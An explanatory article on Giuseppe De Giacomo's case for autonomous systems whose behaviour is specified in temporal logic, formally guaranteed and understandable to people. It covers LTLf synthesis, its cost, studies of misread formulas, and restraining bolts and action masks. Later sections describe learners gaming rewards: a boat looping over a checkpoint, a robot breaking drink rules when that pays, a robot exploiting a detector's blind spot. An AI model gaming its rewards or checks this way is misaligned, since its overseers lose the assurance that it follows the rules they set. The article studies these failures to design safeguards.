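# Giuseppe De Giacomo's arguments for specified, guaranteed and human-understandable autonomous behaviour

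## What does De Giacomo argue about autonomous systems, and where?

Giuseppe De Giacomo is an Italian computer scientist who studies how a machine can reason about what it can do in a given situation, what will follow, and which course of action reaches a goal. He received his doctorate from Sapienza University of Rome in 1995, was a postdoctoral researcher in the University of Toronto's cognitive robotics group, and returned to Sapienza as a faculty member in 1998. He is now a professor of computer science at Oxford. His University of Oxford staff page, *Giuseppe De Giacomo*, lists knowledge representation (writing down facts about the world in a form a program can reason with), planning, program synthesis and business process modelling among his fields. It also lists a 2025–26 course on the foundations of self-programming agents, a description that fits most of the work discussed below.

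Since 2019, alongside this technical work, he has argued that machines that work out their own behaviour are useful but risky. Engineers should therefore state what the behaviour must satisfy, prove that the system satisfies it, and keep the system in a form that people can examine. He makes this argument across talk abstracts, slides and project statements. Most are no longer than a page, so the steps of the argument are easy to find, but he often gives little support for them.

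### The 2019 argument

De Giacomo's fullest short statement of his argument is the abstract of his invited talk at the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence, "Queryable Self-Deliberating Dynamic Systems", in IJCAI's *Invited Talks* (2019). He starts with systems that already operate autonomously in uncertain surroundings: intelligent robots, self-driving cars, factories, networked objects and spaces, and software that runs business processes, such as the steps an organisation takes to handle an order or a claim. He observes that their sensors and moving parts have improved a great deal, but their core logic still consists mainly of hard-wired rules.

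He also counts learned rules as hard-wired if they stay fixed after training. The abstract doesn't say why, but a plausible reason is that a trained controller then links situations to actions as rigidly as a hand-written program does. It may cover many more cases, but it cannot work out a new response to a case outside them. This seems a fair description of the robots and factories of 2019. It fits today's language-model agents less well, since they make and revise plans during a task.

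De Giacomo contrasts such rules with systems that can "deliberate by themselves" when unanticipated circumstances arise, or when people impose new goals, new safety conditions, or new regulations and conventions. The list includes changes in what people want from the machine as well as unforeseen events such as an obstacle. With a fixed program, somebody has to rewrite the code every time people want something different.

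In a later interview for CORDIS's *Developing self-programmable AI devices*, an article on the European Commission's portal for research results, De Giacomo explained why writing more rules is not enough. In many applications, he said, it is "too costly and error-prone" to have software engineers list and handle every adaptation. Where a system deals with the physical world, or with people who act on circumstances that nobody modelled, engineers cannot determine all the adaptations in advance. The cost argument is weaker now that AI writes so much code. The argument about foresight still holds, but it also applies to systems that reason from a description of the world. Such a system can respond to combinations of events that no engineer imagined, but only if the description includes the things involved.

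But De Giacomo argues that giving systems this ability "carries significant risks", so their builders must balance the power with trust. He proposes making the systems queryable, analysable and explainable in human terms, so that people can oversee them. Each system would use a rich model of the world both to work out what to do and to answer questions about its behaviour. If the same model produces both the action and the explanation, then the explanation describes what led to the action, and a supervisor need not worry that it was made up afterwards to sound plausible.

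### WhiteMech

On 4 June 2019 De Giacomo gave a lecture at CiTIUS, a Spanish research centre. The lecture's abstract, CiTIUS's *WhiteMech*, matches the IJCAI text almost word for word, except that the systems are now called "White-Box Self-Programming Mechanisms". "White-box" means that people can inspect how the system works, whereas a black box shows only its inputs and outputs. The new name was also the title of a project, WhiteMech for short, which ran until April 2025. The European Research Council had awarded De Giacomo an Advanced Grant for it in March 2019, worth about €2.5 million according to a press release from Sapienza Università di Roma, *Intelligenza artificiale, materia attiva e precursori sismici* (2019).

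The grant's statement of objectives, in CORDIS's *Studying self-programmable AI devices*, is more ambitious than the talk. The mechanisms should program themselves to reach goals, stay within safe boundaries as their surroundings change, and follow evolving regulations and conventions. The statement balances power with "safety" rather than the talk's "trust". The behaviour must also be "at any moment fully analyzable" and comprehensible to people. The words "fully" and "at any moment" make this a demanding requirement, and the statement describes the project's intentions rather than its results.

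The project's final report, CORDIS's *White-Box Self-Programming Mechanisms*, explains self-programming as the ability to produce a new plan or strategy every time conditions change. In AI, planning means computing a course of action from a description of the domain, a starting state and a goal. The report describes this as program synthesis under assumptions, where the assumptions are the model of the world. The machine writes itself a new program for the task at hand, but the report does not describe it rewriting its own goals.

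De Giacomo explained his ideas to newspaper readers in *la Repubblica* on the day of the award. The article, *Intelligenza artificiale, due italiani tra i ricercatori premiati dall'European Research Council* (D'Alessandro, 2019), describes a system that runs a factory. When a machine breaks down, the system isolates it, brings in a robot from other work, adapts that robot to the missing function, and explains its choices. De Giacomo called this a "plan B" that the AI works out on the spot without halting production. He added that giving AI so much power makes the transparency of its decisions a priority.

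### The basic terms, with one robot

In July 2021 De Giacomo spoke at a workshop of ESSLLI, the European summer school in logic, language and information. The slides, *Reactive Synthesis, Planning and Reinforcement Learning in Linear Temporal Logic* (De Giacomo, 2021), include a convenient example for introducing the vocabulary, a robot that serves drinks and snacks at a cocktail party.

The robot has *autonomy* if it can work out how to serve this room this evening without a programmer having written instructions for each arrangement of tables and guests.

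To do that by reasoning, it needs an *environment model*, an explicit description of what its actions can do and how the world may respond. The model gives the preconditions and effects of each action. For example, the robot can pick up a glass only if it is at the table with an empty gripper. Afterwards, either the gripper holds the glass or the glass has slipped. The robot chooses the action, and the environment determines which of the allowed outcomes occurs.

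A *strategy* is a rule that picks the next action from the history so far. Let F be the set of facts that can change, such as "this guest has a drink", and let A be the set of actions. A situation is the set of facts that hold at one moment, so 2^F is the set of all possible situations. A strategy is then a function σ: (2^F)* → A, which takes any finite sequence of situations and returns one action. It needs the whole sequence because the current situation may not show what happened earlier. For example, a guest with empty hands may already have had a drink and put the glass down.

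In De Giacomo's party example, the strategy must ensure that every person gets exactly one drink and one snack, and that no minor gets alcohol. This is a *declarative specification*, which states what the behaviour must satisfy but leaves open how to achieve it, including the route through the room and the order of service. If the host adds that nobody drinks before the toast, the specification gains a clause but the environment model doesn't change. In the abstract of a keynote that October, *Autonomy in AI*, De Giacomo (2021) insisted on keeping the two separate because the world seldom changes, while the tasks that people set in it change all the time.

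*Reinforcement learning* is another way to get a strategy. The robot learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward, and its designer supplies the rewards, in this case for moving about properly and for completing a delivery. In the slides, a "reasoning agent" has models of its environment and its tasks, while a "learning agent" has neither and collects rewards when it gets things right. Before the party, a nervous host can ask whether the reasoning robot's plan could ever put wine in a child's hand, whereas for the learning robot there is a trained controller and a record of its past behaviour.

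De Giacomo's 2021 workshop talk is the best evidence that he does not oppose machine learning. He said that autonomy requires both reasoning and learning from experience, and he ranked merging them among the most important challenges in the field. In his own version of the party example, the robot learns to move and deliver, while a separate logical component, a "restraining bolt", keeps track of who has received what and steers the learner towards following the rule about drinks.

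### Three demands

In 2020, between the IJCAI and ESSLLI talks, De Giacomo presented the plan for part of TAILOR, a European research network on trustworthy AI. WhiteMech's work on restraining bolts had deeply influenced that part of the proposal, according to the project's final report. To decide for itself how to act, he said in his slides, *WP5*, an agent must reason about the effects of its actions, learn from past or simulated experience, monitor what happens, recognise unexpected outcomes and work out how to deal with them. He then repeated the warning about significant risks and concluded, more definitely than in 2019, that human specifications and oversight must guard the agent's behaviour, and that the behaviour must be verifiable and comprehensible in human terms, and ultimately trustworthy.

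In the IJCAI abstract, De Giacomo called mainly for explanation and oversight. His TAILOR slides add the specification as a safeguard in its own right and focus on proof, through formal verification, model checking (an exhaustive check of a system's possible runs against a stated property) and the automatic synthesis of behaviour that meets safety requirements.

Three demands are bundled together here, and De Giacomo rarely separates them:

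- **An explicit specification.** Somebody writes down what the behaviour must satisfy.
- **A formal guarantee.** There is a proof that the strategy meets the specification in every case that the environment model allows.
- **Behaviour that people can understand.** A person can question the system, follow what it does and see why.

A system can meet any one of these requirements and fail the others. If the host writes down the rule about alcohol and then merely rewards the robot for following it, the host has a specification but no proof that the robot will comply. If a program computes a strategy and proves it correct, but the strategy is a table with a million rows, nobody at the party can read it. Everyone can read a list of ten plain instructions, but a robot following them may still serve wine to a twelve-year-old. The WhiteMech objectives promise mechanisms that are both "human-comprehensible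 and safe by design", which suggests that one design would deliver both. It might, but proving that a system is safe is no evidence that people can understand it.

### Which risks, and in which systems

De Giacomo's argument starts from risk, but these texts barely describe the risks. The IJCAI abstract and the WhiteMech objectives mention "significant risks" and list none. The Oxford project page, WhiteMech's *White-box Self-Programming Mechanisms*, mentions the risk implicit in a self-programming system without describing it. De Giacomo was most specific in the interview for CORDIS. He said that solutions based on generative AI are black boxes, and that this holds back their use in safety-critical systems, where a decision may have serious consequences for safety or security.

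De Giacomo proposes safe boundaries, up-to-date rules and human oversight, so he presumably fears that a machine will leave its safe operating range, break a recently introduced rule, or act in ways its supervisor cannot predict. These are engineering concerns. His argument does not address AI systems that seek power or deceive their developers, which figure heavily in other writing on AI safety. He came closest on the concluding ESSLLI slide, where he asked where an agent's goals come from and mentioned obedient agents, rebellious agents and agents that change their minds through interaction.

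He offers no accident or measurement to support the premise, but few people would dispute it. Most would accept that a machine that chooses its own actions can choose one that nobody has checked, though they disagree about the remedy.

The remedy looks most practical in the settings he has chosen for it. WhiteMech's three "driving applications" were smart manufacturing, smart spaces and business process management. The ESSLLI slides add space missions, where communication delays rule out close control from Earth; warehouse robots that have to resolve clashes among themselves; and factories in which each product may differ from the last. In most of these settings, somebody designed the surroundings and can say what a conveyor belt or an approval step will do. Self-driving cars appear in the 2019 talks but not among WhiteMech's three applications. The grant documents give no reason, but a city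 street is much harder to describe than a production line.

### The record since 2024

Recorded interviews with De Giacomo from 2024 to 2026 are scarce. The only substantial one is the CORDIS article, which is undated but describes WhiteMech as a finished project. His recent talks are technical. At a seminar in Liverpool in March 2025, *From Infinite to Finite Traces and Back* (De Giacomo, 2025), he discussed logics for agents that repeatedly acquire a goal, reason about how to achieve it, and carry out the result. His case about risk and oversight therefore rests mostly on texts from 2019 to 2021 and on project reports that reuse their sentences. This repetition shows that he has held the view steadily, but it adds no independent support.

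The interview goes beyond the earlier texts in two places. De Giacomo described the aim of using reactive synthesis, the automatic construction of a strategy that works whatever the modelled environment does, while a system is in operation. When something exceptional happens, the system would compute a reaction and carry it out "with formal guarantees of correctness". Correctness would then be proved while the system runs, whereas earlier engineers proved it at the design stage. The article also mentions a plan to have generative AI build the mathematical model of a space such as a room, and then to use WhiteMech's techniques to carry out tasks there. Engineers would not have to write the model by hand, but every later guarantee would depend on whether the generated model is right. CORDIS presents the idea as a direction for further research, with no results yet.

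## Why specify behaviour in logic, and what does the guarantee cover?

De Giacomo's preference for rules over programs owes much to research in business process management. In the late 2000s, researchers in that field wanted an alternative to the flowchart, which fixes what an organisation does after each step. They proposed writing down the rules that a process must satisfy, "and nothing else", and extracting the process from the rules. In *Logic, Automata, and Games in Linear Temporal Logics on Finite Traces* (2023), a talk at a planning workshop in New Orleans, De Giacomo called the idea brilliant and applied it to autonomous agents.

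A flowchart allows only the runs that its author thought of drawing. In one of De Giacomo's examples, a customer picks an item, closes the order and pays, but real customers also go back for another item. Flowcharts are also hard to check by eye. The talk includes a parcel-handling chart that Massimiliano de Leoni and colleagues drew with a deliberate flaw that is hard to spot at first sight. If the shop instead has a rule that nobody pays before closing an order, every run that follows the rule is acceptable, and a computer can search for one. De Giacomo connects this with an old hope in computer science, which Moshe Vardi described as turning a specification that people understand into "a program that is known to meet the specifications".

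The guarantee covers only the stated rules. The search may return any behaviour that they don't exclude, including behaviour that the person who wrote the rules would have excluded if they had thought of it.

### Why the runs should end

Linear temporal logic (LTL), which Amir Pnueli applied to program verification in 1977, describes runs that go on forever. This suits an operating system, but De Giacomo argues that it does not suit an agent that plans for itself. In his 2021 workshop talk, he pointed out that the agent, not its designer, holds the model of the environment and does the reasoning. If its task never ended, the agent would be stuck with it for good, and there would be little point in giving it a model to plan with. The agent must therefore finish one task before it takes the next, so the logic should describe runs that end.

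The change affects what formulas mean. On an infinite run, "always eventually happy" requires the agent to be happy infinitely often, so nobody could tell from a finite record of its behaviour whether it complied. On a finite run, the formula requires only that the agent be happy at the last moment.

The argument is convincing for tasks but less so for standing rules. A hospital robot completes each delivery, but a hygiene rule should still apply after all of them are done. De Giacomo's later work allows for such rules. A 2024 talk abstract presents extensions of the finite-trace logics to infinite runs that keep most of the logics' computational advantages.

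People also give an agent new goals while it is still working on old ones. *Incremental LTLf Synthesis* (De Giacomo, Lespérance and colleagues, 2026) studies how the agent can find a strategy that completes the old task, counting what it has already done, and achieves the new goal from now on. The method detects when the two goals conflict, but the paper leaves open which one the agent should then give up.

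### From a formula to a strategy

De Giacomo and Vardi introduced linear temporal logic on finite traces, LTLf, in 2013. A trace is the sequence of situations that a run passes through, numbered here from 0 to n. Besides the usual "and" (∧), "or", "not" (¬) and "if … then" (→), LTLf has operators for time:

- X φ ("next") holds at position i if i < n and φ holds at i + 1.
- F φ ("eventually") holds at i if φ holds at some position j with i ≤ j ≤ n.
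- G φ ("always") holds at i if φ holds at every position j with i ≤ j ≤ n.
- φ U ψ ("until") holds at i if ψ holds at some j with i ≤ j ≤ n, and φ holds at every k with i ≤ k < j.

A trace satisfies a formula if the formula holds at position 0.

Suppose a robot must deliver a sample to a laboratory and may be in the lab only when clean. The specification is

F delivered ∧ G(in_lab → clean).

The robot starts outside and dirty. It can wash, enter or deliver, and it can deliver only in the lab. Washing may fail, while the other two actions always work and never make the robot dirty.

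The next step is to translate the formula into a deterministic finite automaton (DFA), a machine with finitely many states that reads the trace one situation at a time and accepts or rejects it. For this formula, it only has to keep track of whether the robot has delivered the sample and whether it has ever been dirty in the lab. Three states are enough:

| Current state | Robot is dirty in the lab | No breach, sample delivered | No breach, sample not delivered |
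|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting (start) | Broken | Done | Waiting |
| Done (accepting) | Broken | Done | Done |
| Broken | Broken | Broken | Broken |

Reactive synthesis then treats the automaton as a game between the robot and an opponent that represents the environment. The robot picks an action, the opponent picks any outcome the model allows, and the automaton moves to its next state. A strategy is winning if the run satisfies the formula at some point, whatever the opponent picks. In this example, the run satisfies the formula when it reaches Done, where the robot can stop.

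A solver works backwards from Done. If the robot is clean and in the lab, delivering wins at once. If it is clean and outside, it can enter and then deliver, so that position is also winning. But if it is dirty and outside, as it is at the start, entering leads to Broken, and the opponent can make every wash fail. The starting position is therefore not winning, and the solver reports that no strategy guarantees success.

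If the model also includes the assumption that washing fails at most once, the robot needs at most four actions. In the worst case, the first wash fails, the second must work, and the robot then enters and delivers. The robot does not need to sense whether the first wash worked, since it could wash twice regardless. Solvers for agents that cannot observe everything are now publicly available, including the one described in *On-the-fly LTLf Synthesis under Partial Observability* (2026).

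Without that assumption, the robot can still follow a best-effort strategy, meaning that no other strategy succeeds in every environment where it does and in at least one more. Here the robot keeps washing until it is clean, then enters and delivers. Giving up after ten washes is worse, because the eleventh might have worked and stopping early doesn't help in any other environment. If the washer is broken, though, the robot stands at the sink forever, which is hard to reconcile with the argument that tasks should end. A person would call for help, but neither the formula nor the list of actions includes calling for help.

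Another option is to guarantee only part of the specification. For example, the robot can always obey the hygiene rule by staying outside. *Optimal LTLf Synthesis* (2026) addresses specifications that consist of separate clauses and that no strategy can guarantee in full. Depending on the method, its prototype solved 1,005 to 1,060 of the 1,145 such benchmarks within five minutes each.

### What the proof leaves out

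Both versions of the lab have the same formula and robot actions, but only the version with an extra assumption about washing guarantees that the robot can satisfy the formula in at most four actions. The guarantee therefore depends on the model. If the washer fails twice, the proof is still correct but no longer applies to the robot.

This can happen without warning. Researchers often write the goal as "if the assumption holds, the agent achieves the task", as De Giacomo, Lespérance and colleagues do in their benchmarks. When the assumption fails, that statement is true whatever the agent does, so the robot has met its specification even though the sample is still in the corridor. De Giacomo's 2021 slides include a partial safeguard, which is that the environment must be able to satisfy any assumption made about it, whatever the agent does. Otherwise an agent could succeed by forcing the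 assumption to fail.

The guarantee also depends on the choice of a hostile opponent, which De Giacomo's slides contrast with models in which outcomes are random. If each wash has the same nonzero probability of working, independently of the others, a robot that keeps washing will deliver the sample with probability 1, but there is no upper limit on the number of washes. This is weaker than a guarantee of delivery within four actions, but the random model may describe a real washer better than a rule that it never fails twice.

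The guarantee also covers only what the specification requires. The formula does not forbid the robot to block the door or use up all the water, so a hospital cannot rule out either from a proof that the robot satisfies the formula.

### How much does synthesis cost?

Computing such strategies may be impractical for a system of useful size. The automaton for an LTLf formula of size n can have as many as 2^(2^O(n)) states. Ignoring constants, a formula of size ten could mean 2^1024 states, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Solving the game takes time polynomial in the size of the automaton, so building the automaton is the bottleneck. The whole problem is 2EXPTIME-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems that computers can solve in doubly exponential time.

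De Giacomo's best answer in theory is pure-past temporal logic (PPLTL), whose formulas refer only to what has happened so far. In this logic, the lab specification becomes a check at the end of the run that the robot has delivered at some point and was clean whenever it was in the lab. A program can keep each part up to date using the present situation and one bit remembered from the previous step. "Delivered at some point" is true now if the robot delivers now or if the statement was true one step ago. "Clean whenever in the lab" is true now if the rule holds now and held at every earlier step. Ten such parts need ten bits, which have at most 2^10 = 1,024 combinations. This removes one of the two exponentials, and planning for a PPLTL goal is EXPTIME-complete. PPLTL can express exactly the same properties as LTLf, but a rule that is short in one may be long in the other, so the saving depends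 on which rules people need.

De Giacomo, Lespérance and colleagues report that the double-exponential growth is rare in practice. Solvers are also improving. *A Compositional Framework for On-the-Fly LTLf Synthesis* (2025) tested a new solver, Cosy, on 3,380 problems and found that it outperformed four leading tools. But 3,200 of those problems were random formulas, which are weak evidence of how it would perform on problems from factories or hospitals. The researchers checked Cosy's correctness by comparing its answers with those of the other tools, so anyone who relies on a computed strategy also relies on the solver having no bugs.

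The tests of incremental synthesis show the limits more clearly. De Giacomo, Lespérance and colleagues gave their solver an hour on a laptop with 8 GB of memory and added goals one at a time. The solver kept the automata for earlier goals and built only the new one each time. On the simplest plant-watering problem, it handled all 30 goals, averaging about 9 seconds each, while a version that rebuilt everything handled 19, averaging 155 seconds each. With ten plants, the incremental solver handled 15. On a problem about incrementing a counter, it handled 19 of 30 goals for an eight-bit counter and none for a nine-bit counter, which has only 512 values.

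Standing rules seem to make synthesis only slightly harder. *Emerson-Lei and Manna-Pnueli Games for LTLf+ and PPLTL+ Synthesis* (2025) presented the first solver for the infinite-run extensions. In *Symbolic Synthesis for LTLf+ Obligations* (2026), De Giacomo, Hagemeier and colleagues studied specifications that, like the lab example, combine rules to keep at all times with goals to reach eventually. They found synthesis about as effective for these as for plain LTLf. Such combinations account for 25 of 55 patterns in a standard catalogue of specifications.

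The objection that the method is too demanding is therefore strong when one large specification covers a whole system, but much weaker when the method uses a few short rules and a compact model, as De Giacomo usually presents it.

### Do people write and read the formulas correctly?

The second objection is harder to answer. A proof is only as useful as the formula, and people often get formulas wrong.

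Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues began the work reported in *Little Tricky Logic* (2022) after a roboticist made a mistake while explaining LTL at a research colloquium and nobody present noticed. They ran four rounds of tests over two years. In the first, 90 students wrote and answered questions that helped identify likely misconceptions. The later rounds tested 57 students, 29 researchers who already knew some LTL, and 11 students who reasoned aloud. Participants translated between formulas and English in both directions, and judged whether particular traces satisfied a formula.

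De Giacomo joined a follow-up on finite traces, which Greenman, Prasad and colleagues, in *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*, based on five sets of survey data. Two of its groups were students on a course about self-programming agents. Another came mainly from a research symposium on finite-trace logics. The shares of wrong answers in the two studies were:

| Group | Logic tested | Writing a formula | Describing a formula |
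|---|---|---|---|
| 57 logic students | LTL | 47% | 23% |
| 29 researchers | LTL | 28% | 15% |
| 11 logic students | LTL | 47% | 24% |
| 22 agent-course students, 2023 | LTLf and LTL | 21% | 16% |
| 18 agent-course students, 2024 | LTLf and LTL | 25% | 16% |
| 24 symposium respondents | LTLf and LTL | 34% | 20% |

The table does not rank experts against students, because the groups did not all answer the same questions and the symposium respondents may have rushed. But the questions were about toy systems, such as a panel with three coloured lights, and real specifications are longer.

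In the 2022 study, the most common error in writing formulas was leaving out a G. In the lab example, this would give F delivered ∧ (in_lab → clean). The hygiene rule then applies only to the first moment, when the robot is outside, so it is true whatever happens later. The robot can walk in dirty and deliver the sample in two actions. The solver, which previously reported that no strategy could guarantee success, now finds one, and its proof is valid.

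A formula can change meaning on finite traces. On an infinite trace, G(red → X(¬red ∧ X red)) describes a light that, once red, keeps blinking. On a finite trace, it holds only if the light is never red, because every red moment requires another one two steps later and the trace has to end. Seven answers in the follow-up missed this.

Checking a finished specification is no easier. *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic* (2023) tested people on signal temporal logic, a relative of LTL, and concluded that such specifications are not inherently interpretable by humans and that experts overestimate how interpretable they are. In *STL: Still Tricky Logic*, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) tested whether working through examples would help. Their 55 participants judged whether every run that followed a robot's rules in a grid game would win. Some had to produce example runs before answering, and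 some of those also got feedback on whether their examples obeyed the rules. Accuracy was 62% in the control group, 66% with examples and 67% with examples and feedback, where guessing would give 50%. Neither the group nor familiarity with formal methods made a significant difference.

One participant found it useful to imagine that the robot was trying to lose, which is a good method. A solver does much the same when it assumes the environment will produce the worst outcome. Hurley and colleagues suggest that software could find such awkward cases and show them to people. This looks more promising than asking people to read formulas more carefully.

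Training may also help. In *A Misconception-Driven Adaptive Tutor for Linear Temporal Logic*, Prasad, Greenman and colleagues (2025) built an online tutor that picks questions based on each learner's mistakes. By April 2025, about 254 people had given 2,261 answers. Of these, 23% were wrong, and a missing G was again the most common problem.

A more direct reply is to avoid showing people the formulas. *Eventually, Understanding* (Prasad, Greenman and colleagues, 2026) presents a method in which a language model proposes several formulas for an English requirement. Software then finds runs that one formula allows and another forbids, and a person decides whether each run is acceptable. For the lab, one such run would show a dirty robot walking in, which a person can reject without knowing what G means. Participants with essentially no knowledge of LTL needed a median of 8 to 13 such decisions,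 depending on the problem. The method can only choose among the proposed formulas, so if they all omit the same rule, comparing them will not reveal the omission.

*Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026) builds the LTLf formula from labelled runs and answers to plain-language questions, without starting from a list of candidates. The method found the intended formula in every benchmark with few questions. It has not yet been tested with human users or with labels that are sometimes wrong.

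## How should logic limit what a learning system does?

The solvers described so far need a model of the world, and for some skills nobody can write one. An engineer can state that each guest gets one drink, but can't describe exactly how a wet glass moves in a gripper. A robot can learn the grip by trial and error, so De Giacomo pairs a learner with a reasoning component. In his 2023 talk, he showed the two observing the same world through different sensors. The learner receives low-level features, such as the position of a ball, while the reasoning component receives fluents, which are high-level facts that can change, such as "this guest has been served".

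The reasoning component can reward the learner for following the rules, or it can remove forbidden actions from the learner's options. De Giacomo has worked on both methods. Only removing actions can guarantee that the learner never breaks a rule, and that guarantee depends on certain conditions.

### The restraining bolt

*Foundations for Restraining Bolts* (De Giacomo, Iocchi and colleagues, 2019) describes a component that rewards a learner for following rules. The name comes from Star Wars, where owners fit their droids with a "restraining bolt" to limit what they do.

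A Markov decision process (MDP) models the learner with a set of states S, a set of actions A, a probability for each next state s′ given the present state s and action a, and a reward R(s, a, s′). The agent is given only S and A and learns the rest by trying actions. "Markov" means that the next state and the reward depend only on the present state and action. A rule such as "one drink each" doesn't fit this model, because the right reward for a delivery depends on earlier deliveries.

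The bolt has its own fluents and a list of pairs (φᵢ, rᵢ). Each φᵢ is an LTLf formula about the fluents, and rᵢ is the reward for satisfying it. Software turns each formula into an automaton with a set of states Qᵢ. Each step then works as follows:

1. The agent chooses an action, and the world changes.
2. The agent's sensors give it a new state s′, while the bolt's sensors determine which fluents now hold.
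3. The bolt uses these fluents to move each automaton to its next state.
4. The bolt sends the agent the new automaton states, plus the reward rᵢ for every automaton that is now in an accepting state.
5. The agent learns from its own reward and the bolt's rewards added together.

The learning algorithm stays the same and only gains a few inputs. The agent never receives the fluents. If an automaton moves to a "broken" state when the party robot takes beer to the corner table, the robot can learn to avoid that delivery without any concept of a child. De Giacomo and colleagues point out that this also allows simpler robots, which need no sensors for recognising people, and that one bolt can serve several different agents.

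Their main theorem concerns the MDP whose states combine the agent's state with the automaton states, Q₁ × … × Qₘ × S. They prove that an optimal strategy for this MDP is also optimal for the original problem, in which the agent could use its whole history. A strategy is optimal if it earns the highest expected total of both kinds of reward.

The paper states the condition that each action gives fixed probabilities for the next features and fluents, given the present ones. The proof also relies on a stronger condition, that the present fluents add no information about what happens next once the agent's state, the automaton states and the action are known. De Giacomo and colleagues justify this step by correctly noting that the next automaton states depend only on the present automaton states and the next fluents, but the next fluents may depend on the present fluents.

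Suppose, for example, that the lab robot from the previous section has no sensor for cleanliness. While it is outside, its automaton is in the state Waiting whether or not the last wash worked. A strategy that uses only the robot's position and the automaton state must pick the same action every time, so the robot either washes forever or walks in dirty. Washing three times and then entering would be better, but the robot would have to keep count of its washes. Designers therefore need to check that the agent's features or the automata record everything that matters for the next step.

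### Breakout and the cocktail party

De Giacomo and colleagues tested the bolt in the video game Breakout, in which a paddle bounces a ball against rows of bricks. One agent could only move the paddle, while another could also fire straight up. Both received the position of the paddle and the position and direction of the ball, and earned a reward for each brick they hit. The bolt, which detected which bricks remained, added the rule that the agent must clear the columns from left to right.

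Both agents learned the rule from the same bolt, though with different strategies. The firing agent trained for five minutes on a 4×6 wall, and the paddle-only agent trained for an hour on a 4×5 wall. The method can evidently work in Breakout even though the game does not strictly meet the theorem's stronger condition. It falls short because the next bounce depends on bricks that the agent's features leave out, and the automaton only has to record which columns are finished.

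In the party experiment, the robot received its own position and the locations of the people, drinks and snacks. It could not tell people apart or remember whom it had served. Without a bolt, it would learn to bring any item to any person by the shortest path. The bolt tracked each guest's identity, age and received items, and rewarded the robot for serving everyone exactly one drink and one snack, with no alcohol for minors. With two guests and four deliveries to make, the robot took about a minute of simulation to settle on a strategy that followed the rules.

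The guests sat in fixed places, which made the problem easier. A robot can learn not to take beer to the child's seat, but if the child sits somewhere else the next evening, the robot's features don't show the change. De Giacomo and colleagues also chose time limits long enough for training to always find a strategy that followed the rules. The experiments therefore show that restraining bolts can work, but not how often they fail when training is shorter or the task is harder.

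### Why a reward is not a prohibition

Suppose the party robot earns a reward of 12 by handing out whatever is nearest. If it follows the rules, it takes longer and earns only 4 from deliveries, plus 6 from the bolt. The robot will learn to break the rules because 12 is more than 10. This strategy is optimal in the theorem's sense, so more training will not help.

The designer can raise the bolt's reward r. If an attempt to follow the rules succeeds with probability p, and the robot earns its 4 either way, it will prefer to try only if 4 + pr > 12, or r > 8/p. A reward of 9 is enough if every attempt succeeds, but if half of them fail, r must be above 16. The designer seldom knows these numbers in advance. De Giacomo and colleagues say the bolt requires only the rough size of the agent's own rewards, and they do not cover how to choose the scale.

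They acknowledge that they therefore do not guarantee that the agent follows the rules during or after training. The bolt may even require something the agent cannot do. Formally checking a finished strategy would require a model of how the agent's actions affect the fluents, and the method was designed to work without one.

Later work tries to make the rewards more reliable. *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts* (Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, 2024) penalises violations instead of rewarding compliance. Designers still had to tune the penalties by trial and error and retrain the agent whenever a rule changed. *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour* (Neufeld and colleagues, 2025) treats each rule as a separate objective and lets an algorithm choose the weights. According to the researchers' Robohub summary of the same title,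 they prove that optimal behaviour then minimises violations as long as the rules do not conflict. This solves the 12-against-10 problem for a fully trained agent. But that agent may still commit some violations, and an agent that is still learning can break any rule.

Another option is to keep violations and rewards separate. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) describes an earlier design by Neufeld, in which the agent estimates each action's reward and violations separately, then narrows down its actions using one estimate at a time. If it considers violations first, no amount of reward can make it choose an action with more estimated violations, though the estimates may be wrong.

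### Removing forbidden actions

A shield removes an action before the agent can choose it. *Pure Past Action Masking* (Alechina, 2023) gives the example of a car heading for a cliff. The shield forbids driving on in the same direction but allows the car to stop or turn. It has to look ahead, so its designers need at least a simplified model of the environment. They then solve a game much like the one in reactive synthesis, with the same doubly exponential worst case.

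Varricchione, Alechina and colleagues (2024), in *Pure-Past Action Masking*, a paper that De Giacomo co-wrote, look at the past instead. For each action, the designer writes a PPLTL formula, and the agent may choose the action only if its formula is true now. At the party, the robot may serve a guest in either of two cases:

- It is holding a snack and has not yet served that guest a snack.
- It is holding a drink, has not yet served that guest a drink, and either the guest is an adult or the drink contains no alcohol.

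The mask needs no model of the robot or the room. It stores the one bit that PPLTL needs for each part of a formula and passes these bits to the agent as extra inputs.

Varricchione and colleagues prove that an agent trained this way can learn any strategy that is optimal among those that obey the mask. The agent can never choose a masked action, even during training. Its extra inputs include the current values of the fluents used in the formulas, so the proof avoids the gap in the bolt's theorem. The trade-off is that the agent no longer ignores the fluents.

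Varricchione and colleagues compared the two methods on a larger party, with four guests on a 5×5 grid, in ten runs of 4,000 attempts each. The robot with a bolt broke the rules a median of 164.5 times, which the masked robot could not do. The masked robot also earned more reward and took less time to learn to make all its deliveries. They attribute this to its having fewer actions to choose from.

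They also tested a boat that should sail clockwise around a track with four checkpoints. Each step subtracts 1 from the reward and reaching a checkpoint clockwise adds 3, so a boat can gain 1 every two steps by moving back and forth over one checkpoint. The ordinary learner did this and scored 0 for progress around the track, while the masked learner reached the maximum of 100. But the mask allowed each move only after certain checkpoints, so its designers had largely written the correct route into it. The test therefore shows only that a mask can block a loophole its designers already know about.

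Masks also cannot make an agent do anything. The party mask ensures that each guest gets at most one drink, but the robot still needs a reward to deliver any drinks. It makes sense to use masks for things that must never happen and rewards for things that should eventually happen. By his 2023 talk, De Giacomo was presenting restraining bolts that worked as shields, allowing an action only if the history satisfies its formula.

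### When the bolt misreads a fluent

Both methods depend on what the bolt's sensors detect. If an age detector mistakes a child for an adult, the mask will allow the robot to serve the beer, and the proof will still be valid. If the detector makes this mistake 2% of the time, independently on each occasion, the chance of at least one mistake in 50 attempts to serve a child is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. Training could make such mistakes more common. If serving beer earns a reward and the detector fails when the robot approaches from behind, the robot may learn to approach from behind.

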